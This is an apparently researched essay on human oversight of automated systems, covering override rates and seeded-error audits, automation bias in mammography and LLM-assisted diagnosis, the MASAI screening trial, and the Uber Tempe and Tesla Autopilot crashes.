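In August 2026, both sides proposed new deadlines in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The patients would ask the court by 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of a larger group, and written arguments on that request would finish in March 2027. An existing order sets the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

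### How to read an override rate

The time a person spends reviewing each case is rarely public. Researchers more often report an override rate, the share of cases in which a person changes the machine's output. An extreme example comes from Poland, where job centres began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, the software assigned a profile, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases.

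It is tempting to conclude that the clerks were rubber-stamping. They may have been, but the rate alone cannot prove it, because people rarely need to override a good system. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong outputs that the clerk catches, and $f$ the share of correct outputs that she changes by mistake. The override rate is then:

$$r = ec + (1 - e)f$$

Very different offices can have the same $r$. In the invented figures below, clerks in each office handle 10,000 cases and override 58 of them, which gives the Polish rate.

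| Office | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs changed | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful clerks | 60 | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| Poor software, inattentive clerks | 1,000 | 58 | 0 | 942 |
| Poor software, clerks who override at random | 1,000 | 6 | 52 | 1,046 |

A high override rate would be just as ambiguous, since it could come from bad software or from clerks who distrust good software. The official rate can also miss some disagreement, because a clerk who expects the software to assign the wrong profile might adjust the answers she enters instead of overriding the result.

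The finding behind the SCHUFA ruling has the same problem. Banks that almost always refuse people with low scores may be following the score blindly, or they may be examining each applicant and reaching the same conclusion. Statistics on refusals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

An office can measure $c$ directly with seeded errors. It plants cases with known mistakes among the real ones and counts how many the clerks catch. In the first office of the table, clerks should catch about 97% of the planted errors, and in the second about 6%. If an office plants 100 errors and its clerks catch none, it can be about 95% confident that they would catch fewer than 3% of similar ones. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, though, and the office must remove them before they affect anybody.

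Another test is to have the clerk record her own decision before she sees the computer's. Suppose her first decision differs from the software's in 120 of 1,000 sampled cases, and after seeing its answer she keeps her own in only 6. She has switched to the software's answer in 95% of the disagreements. The software may have been right in some of them, so someone else has to establish the correct answer in the disputed cases. If most of the decisions she abandoned were correct, the office has found automation bias. The test takes extra time, but the office only needs to run it on a random sample of cases.

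If the former employees' account is accurate, Cigna's doctors would have missed planted errors. Such an error could be a claim with a mismatched code and a patient file that clearly justifies the test. A doctor who never opens the file can't tell that claim from any other in the batch.

### When human involvement counts as meaningful

European data protection authorities tried to rule out token reviewers in guidelines revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by faking human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. This last requirement implies that the reviewer needs enough time, since nobody can consider a file in 1.2 seconds.

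The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes a similar view. Its guidance on AI warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. This is a sensible way to use an override rate. A low rate is a reason to require the organisation to produce evidence of real review, such as the results of tests with seeded errors.

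Cigna's medical directors were qualified doctors whose signatures were required, so they probably had the competence and formal authority to oversee the decisions. According to the former employees, they lacked the evidence and time. A Polish clerk had met the person whose profile she was reviewing, so she had some evidence of her own. It is harder to tell from outside whether she had enough time and felt free to disagree. An organisation can give a reviewer full formal authority and still discourage her from using it, for example by ranking staff on speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

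The UK has since put this idea into law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. But the Act also allows solely automated decisions in many more situations, keeping the strict limits mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, the organisation must inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to the GDPR, which would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

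A reasonable argument for this approach is that a law forbidding fully automated refusals gives companies a reason to hire someone to sign them. An openly automated decision with a good appeal process may protect people better than one that a person only signs. But appeals correct refusals only after they are made, and only for people who ask. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and no one would reconsider the other 285,000.

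## Mammogram reading: when AI advice helps and when it misleads

A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram looks at the evidence, unlike Cigna's doctors, who reportedly never opened the patient files. The radiologist is in the loop because no woman goes back for further tests until a radiologist recalls her. AI can change what the radiologist sees before deciding, and whether a colleague also reads the image.

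### Three ways to divide the reading

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every examination, which usually consists of two X-ray views of each breast. They can take a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman. The work is repetitive and, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), involves hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Many countries also have too few breast radiologists, so health services want to know whether software can take over part of the second reading.

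One option is to use AI as a prompt. The software marks suspicious spots on the image, and the radiologist sees the marks while she reads or just afterwards.

AI can also act as one of the two readers. Karin Dembrower and colleagues tested this in Sweden in the ScreenTrustCAD study. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and any examination the AI scored above a set risk level went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This let the researchers compare several combinations of readers on the same women. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that one radiologist plus the AI did about as well as two radiologists, with fewer false alarms.

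The third option is to let AI sort the examinations by risk. Two people read the high-risk ones and one person reads the rest.

| Role of the AI | What the radiologist sees | Who can still find a cancer that the AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Marks on the image | Two radiologists, both of whom see no mark |
| One of two readers | Nothing from the AI until the consensus meeting | One radiologist, who does not know the AI's result |
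| Sorting by risk | Usually a risk score | One radiologist, who may know that the score is low |

A radiologist still decides on every recall in all three arrangements. But when AI sorts the cases, nobody approves its decision that a particular image needs only one reader. Staff control that decision through the cut-off score set in advance.

### What wrong advice does to a reader

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

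| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Every image came with a suggestion, so the table compares results with good and bad advice but doesn't include results for the same people working alone. Part of each gap may therefore be the benefit of good advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the answers. Although the experiment is strong evidence that radiologists can be misled, it is a poor guide to how often this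 happens in a clinic.

Later studies included readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. By this measure, experience fully protected readers in this study, but only partly protected those in Dratsch's. The groups were small, though, and a mark on an artery may be easier to check than a rating for a whole breast.

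AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test, so the drop may not be as large in ordinary screening. The result still matters for oversight because a hospital most needs the human reader when the AI misses a cancer.

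In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### Written advice from language models

A radiologist can check an AI's mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but checking a language model's written diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the explanation directly. In one randomized trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

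Two newer trials measured what happens when the model is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle errors that a trained doctor should still be able to identify.

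Doctors given sound advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably larger. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors immune to flawed advice, but the training may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

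*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a preprint, reports a trial of one remedy. In it, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers derived the rating from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

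The cue shows the doctor which answers to spend time on. It works only if the other models don't make the same mistake as the first. The researchers planted errors in one model's advice, which is the kind of error this method is well suited to catch. If all the models made the same error, the cue could mark the wrong answer as reliable. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors did better with the cues than they would have alone.

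Advice from language models can also help. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that it improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased output sharply reduced the benefit. Less experienced doctors may therefore gain the most from advice but also be the least able to reject it when it is wrong.

### The MASAI trial

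The strongest evidence for AI in screening comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. They excluded 19 women from the analysis.

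In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but it hid the marks at first, and the radiologists were told to switch them on only after finishing their own reading. The program labeled roughly the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and the radiologists were told to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

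The main outcome came later because it required at least two years of follow-up. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
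|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened with 44% fewer readings, and that the number of false alarms barely changed.

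The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It does show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse, which is what the researchers had set out to establish.

The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Adding the cancers found at screening brings the totals to 420 and 355. Randomization should have put roughly equal numbers of cancers in both groups, so unless the gap is chance, AI-supported reading found about 65 cancers that would not have come to light during follow-up under the usual method. Many of these may be dangerous tumours caught early. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they might never have harmed the woman.

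Radiologists found only three low-grade cases of the most common non-invasive cancer in each group, which is reassuring. But they found 100 invasive cancers of the lowest grade with AI and 67 without. Sánchez points out that MASAI didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### Why this division of work succeeded

MASAI removed second readings mainly from examinations that were unlikely to show cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), a Norwegian study, applied the version of Transpara used in MASAI to past examinations. Transpara gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. In MASAI, only 7.2% of examinations got that score, so radiologists could focus their double reading on a small group that contained most of the detectable cancers.

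The radiologists also formed their own opinion of the image before they saw any marks, and they often rejected the software's warnings. They recalled only 38.9% of the women with the special high-risk label, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. They did not recall roughly 400 women whom the software ranked among the most suspicious. If they had followed the software every time, many more healthy women would have had further tests.

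When the software failed to analyse 342 examinations, radiologists read them in the usual way, so the technical failure led to more human attention.

But MASAI tested the sorting, the visible scores and the marks together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each. Earlier studies in Sweden and Hungary, which used AI differently, found only 4–5% more cancers. Hernström and colleagues suggest that their gain may have been larger because they used different software and because radiologists had the AI's information as they read. They also saw detection improve between the first 80,000 women and the full trial, possibly because the radiologists learned to work with the system.

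MASAI did not measure automation bias, because the researchers planted no errors. All but two of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and they used one AI product with one manufacturer's X-ray machines in a country that recalls few women. A clinic that bought the same software but had junior readers who see the marks immediately would be using a different method.

### Fourteen missed cancers among 10,000 examinations

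Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 70 of them have breast cancer. The software flags 80% of the cancers and wrongly flags 7% of the healthy women. These invented figures are of the same order as the Swedish and Norwegian results.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 695 | 751 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 9,235 | 9,249 |
| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

The software is right 9,291 times and wrong 709 times. Most of its errors are false alarms, and each comes with a mark that shows the radiologist where to look. The 14 missed cancers have no mark. To find them, she has to search 9,249 images that all look equally clear to the software. If $p$ is the share of women with cancer, $s$ the share of cancers flagged and $f$ the share of healthy women flagged, the chance that an unflagged image contains a cancer is:

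$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)} = \frac{0.0014}{0.0014+0.9235} \approx \frac{1}{661}$$

Most of MASAI's radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. A radiologist who read 5,000 would see seven of these missed cancers a year. If she accepted every unflagged image as normal, she would be right 99.85% of the time. She would seldom learn of her mistakes, because a woman whose cancer she missed might not be diagnosed for another year or two. She would learn from daily experience to trust the software, and people become less attentive when they monitor for something that almost never happens.

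The risk score itself may make it harder for radiologists to catch cancers that the software misses. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly to make them more alert with high-risk images and less inclined to raise false alarms with low-risk ones. This is sensible on average, but a missed cancer is likely to have a low score, so the radiologist sees it when she least expects cancer. Under MASAI's rules, she is also the only reader of a low-scoring image.

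Software that creates this problem can still save lives overall. If the eye-tracking result held in practice, radiologists would find about 10 of the 14 unflagged cancers without AI and between 5 and 6 with it, a loss of about 4.5. To offset this, the AI would have to help them find 4.5 more of the 56 flagged cancers, an improvement of 8 percentage points. MASAI's results suggest that a well-designed system can exceed that. However, the gains and losses fall on different women, and an average does not show those who lose.

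A radiologist cannot work out the software's miss rate from her own cases, so somebody has to monitor the totals. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what can happen when nobody does. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently, and clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, Sánchez reports, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The equivalent check in a screening programme is to match interval cancers against the scores the software gave them. This is part of the longer-term oversight that Gaube and colleagues assign to people other than the front-line reader.

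### Skill after months with AI

To catch the software's errors, a person must also still be able to do the work without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that highlights possible growths on the screen helps while it is on. In one randomized trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and in 40.4% when they did not.

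Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

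The main objection is that the study was observational, so doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the patients before and after were different people. If doctors tended to use the new AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas, and the rate would have dropped even if the doctors had lost no skill. The season or other changes at the centres could also have contributed. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, and his search found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they got used to AI. Even if the drop is real, three months of data cannot show whether it lasts, or whether the doctors had lost skill or were just paying less attention.

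MASAI cannot settle this for mammography because its radiologists still read without AI in about half their sessions. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. Staff at a hospital that uses AI for every examination would get no such practice, but they would have to read unaided when the software failed. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians perform without AI, but researchers have yet to test whether such audits make patients safer.

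## The Uber test car in Tempe and Tesla Autopilot: drivers who only watch

Screening software waits for a radiologist to decide, but a car that steers itself keeps moving while its driver looks away. The driver is "on the loop", meaning she does not approve the car's actions in advance but can take over at any moment by steering or braking. In Arizona in 2018 and in Florida in 2019, a driver in this position was not watching the road when the car killed someone.

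Uber was testing software meant to drive a mapped route entirely by itself, with a person behind the wheel because the software was unfinished. Tesla's Autopilot, by contrast, is driver assistance sold to ordinary customers. It can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat of a Volvo XC90 on its second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had limited its software to mapped routes and testing to speeds of up to 45 mph. It also required Vasquez to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. Ahead of the car, Elaine Herzberg, 49, began to walk her bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

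The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction or action | Vasquez |
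|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Standing still or travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Looking down |
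| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; starts a one-second pause before any braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

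The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. Herzberg died at the scene.

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions every time it changed the object's label. Without those positions it could not detect her movement, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted her path from how objects with that label normally move. Vehicles and bicycles normally follow their lane, so it predicted that she would travel alongside the car when she was walking into its path.

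The software never labeled her a pedestrian. Even the right label might not have helped immediately, because Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian. But Uber's training prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

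### One second without braking

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car needed to brake harder than Uber allowed the software to. Uber's limit was 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Police tests showed that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road.

Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in such an emergency. The company called this "action suppression" and introduced it because the software might brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

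If permitted braking could still prevent the crash after the pause, the software braked. Otherwise it only sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. A rough calculation shows how much that choice could matter. Judging by the car's recorded speeds, Herzberg was about 21 metres ahead when the pause began. If the car had braked at Uber's own limit from that moment, its speed on reaching her would have been:

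$$v=\sqrt{v_0^2-2ad}=\sqrt{19.3^2-2\times 7\times 21}\approx 8.9\ \text{m/s}$$

Here $v_0$ is the car's speed in metres per second, $a$ is the deceleration and $d$ is the distance. The result is about 20 mph instead of 39. The true figure would have been higher, because brakes take time to reach full force and Uber limited how quickly that force could build.

The Volvo came with a factory-installed system that warned the driver and braked for pedestrians. Uber's software disabled this system whenever the software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Volvo's system sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to get out of its path,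 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Uber had turned off a working safeguard and relied mainly on Vasquez's attention instead.

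### How long an attentive driver had

Nothing blocked Vasquez's view of Herzberg from 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was then still coming out of a bend, where drivers seldom look beyond their own lane. It reached the straight part of the road 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the crash site.

The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the software's first detection. The estimate is cautious because it leaves out the extra time a braking car takes to reach Herzberg. For the time condition, this means a driver had roughly 2 to 4 seconds to notice her, judge the danger and brake. Someone watching the road with a foot over the pedal could probably have done it. Vasquez looked up about 4.6 seconds after the first detection, so the time to brake had passed before she could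 judge the danger.

A better alarm would have been enough only if it came much earlier. About 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez took control three seconds after the software announced that it was disengaging. That message was routine, so her response may not have been her fastest, but the alert before the crash gave her only 0.2 seconds. Even an alert at the start of the pause would have given her only 1.2 seconds. To warn her in time, the software would have had to respond to its own uncertainty, for example by slowing the car when an object's label kept changing.

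### Why watching a reliable system fails

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and without incident, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

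In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge also criticised the practice of automating a process and leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that even highly motivated people cannot stay vigilant for long. When they have to step in, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill and a better grasp of the situation than normal.

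The NTSB calls this loss of attention "automation complacency". It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so better software can make the remaining failures harder to catch. Suppose a car's software makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and the driver catches 90% of them, which leaves 100. Engineers then reduce the mistakes to 100 over the same distance. If the driver now catches only half, 50 remain and the car is safer than before. But if she stops watching altogether, all 100 remain and the car is no safer than it was before the software improved.

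Experiments support the general pattern. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) combined data from 18 experiments, counting automation as higher when it covered later stages of a task or did more within a stage. More automation improved people's routine performance and reduced their workload, but it also reduced their situation awareness and worsened their performance when the automation failed.

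Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the 18 experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, where their own research did not show this trade-off. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simpler tasks. They prefer to study each complex setting and draw design principles from the results. Their objection is strongest for places such as control rooms, where several trained people run a process together. It seems weaker for Tempe, where one person sat alone on a familiar loop with little to do.

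Findings on ordinary drivers are mixed too. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior*, note that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road with partial automation, while others did not. Some also found no difference in mental workload between partially automated and manual driving. Drivers do not inevitably look away, but a company that relies on their constant attention needs to check that they are watching the road.

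Uber could check on its operators because a camera in each car filmed them, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, fired nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

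Until the autumn of 2017, a second Uber employee sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events on a laptop. That employee was also the person most likely to notice if the driver looked away. Uber then gave the driver a tablet to record the events herself and used the extra staff to run more cars. The driver now had more to do and no colleague to remind her to watch the road.

When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause and limited testing to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. These changes made safety depend less on the operator's vigilance and gave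 the operator more time to act.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019) and faced no criminal charge. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no further reasons (quoted by the law firm Jones Day, 2019).

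Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article that raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in her situation. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce her felony conviction to a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

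The two sides disagreed about what she had been looking at. Authorities said she was streaming the TV show *The Voice* on a phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a second phone on her knee. Soon after the crash, she had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts.

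Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job", to keep her eyes on the road. Some scholars say that the person nearest an automated system often becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely controlled. Vasquez is an imperfect example because she had working brakes and probably enough time to use them, but Uber had designed a job that people predictably do badly.

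### How Autopilot checks for attention

The NTSB had already blamed driver inattention and overreliance on automation for two Tesla collisions, one in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and one in Culver City, California, in 2018.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB, which has no power to require such changes, recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to sense whether drivers are paying attention and to alert those who are not.

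At the time of the 2019 Florida crash, Autopilot switched itself off if the driver's hands were off the wheel for too long. According to the legal-education site Quimbee, experts for the victims testified that a driver could get around this lockout by shifting into park and back into drive. Checking for hands on the wheel also gives little information about where the driver is looking, which Uber's later cameras tracked.

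The same experts criticised the lack of a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot. Tesla had designed it for divided highways with controlled access, but drivers could switch it on wherever there were lane markings. Uber's software had faults, but it would not start outside its mapped routes.

WYSU (2025) reports that federal regulators have opened several investigations into Tesla's driver-assistance systems. In the most important one, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. Tesla then recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more warnings and checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was enough. Tesla maintains that its cars are safe as long as drivers pay attention, and that the technology prevents crashes.

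### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had set the cruise control to 45 mph but was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph, according to CleanTechnica (2025). He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) reports that Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, was standing beside the Tahoe with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured. McGee said the car had given him no warning.

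McGee, the driver, settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to trial. Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims proceed. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Bloom held that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Bloom also allowed the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, partly because they might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

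In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which relays reporting by Electrek. That left 67% with McGee. Tesla owes $19.5 million to the Benavides estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages shared between them, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The first two sums total $42.6 million, which is 33% of about $129 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

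A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, so it could find McGee mostly responsible and still make Tesla pay. A criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty, and prosecutors choose whom to charge. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in December 2019 and killed two people, prosecutors charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter. LAist describes this as apparently the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system.

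In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the Florida verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed the company, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages. That cap would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, but would not reduce it if based on the full $129 million.

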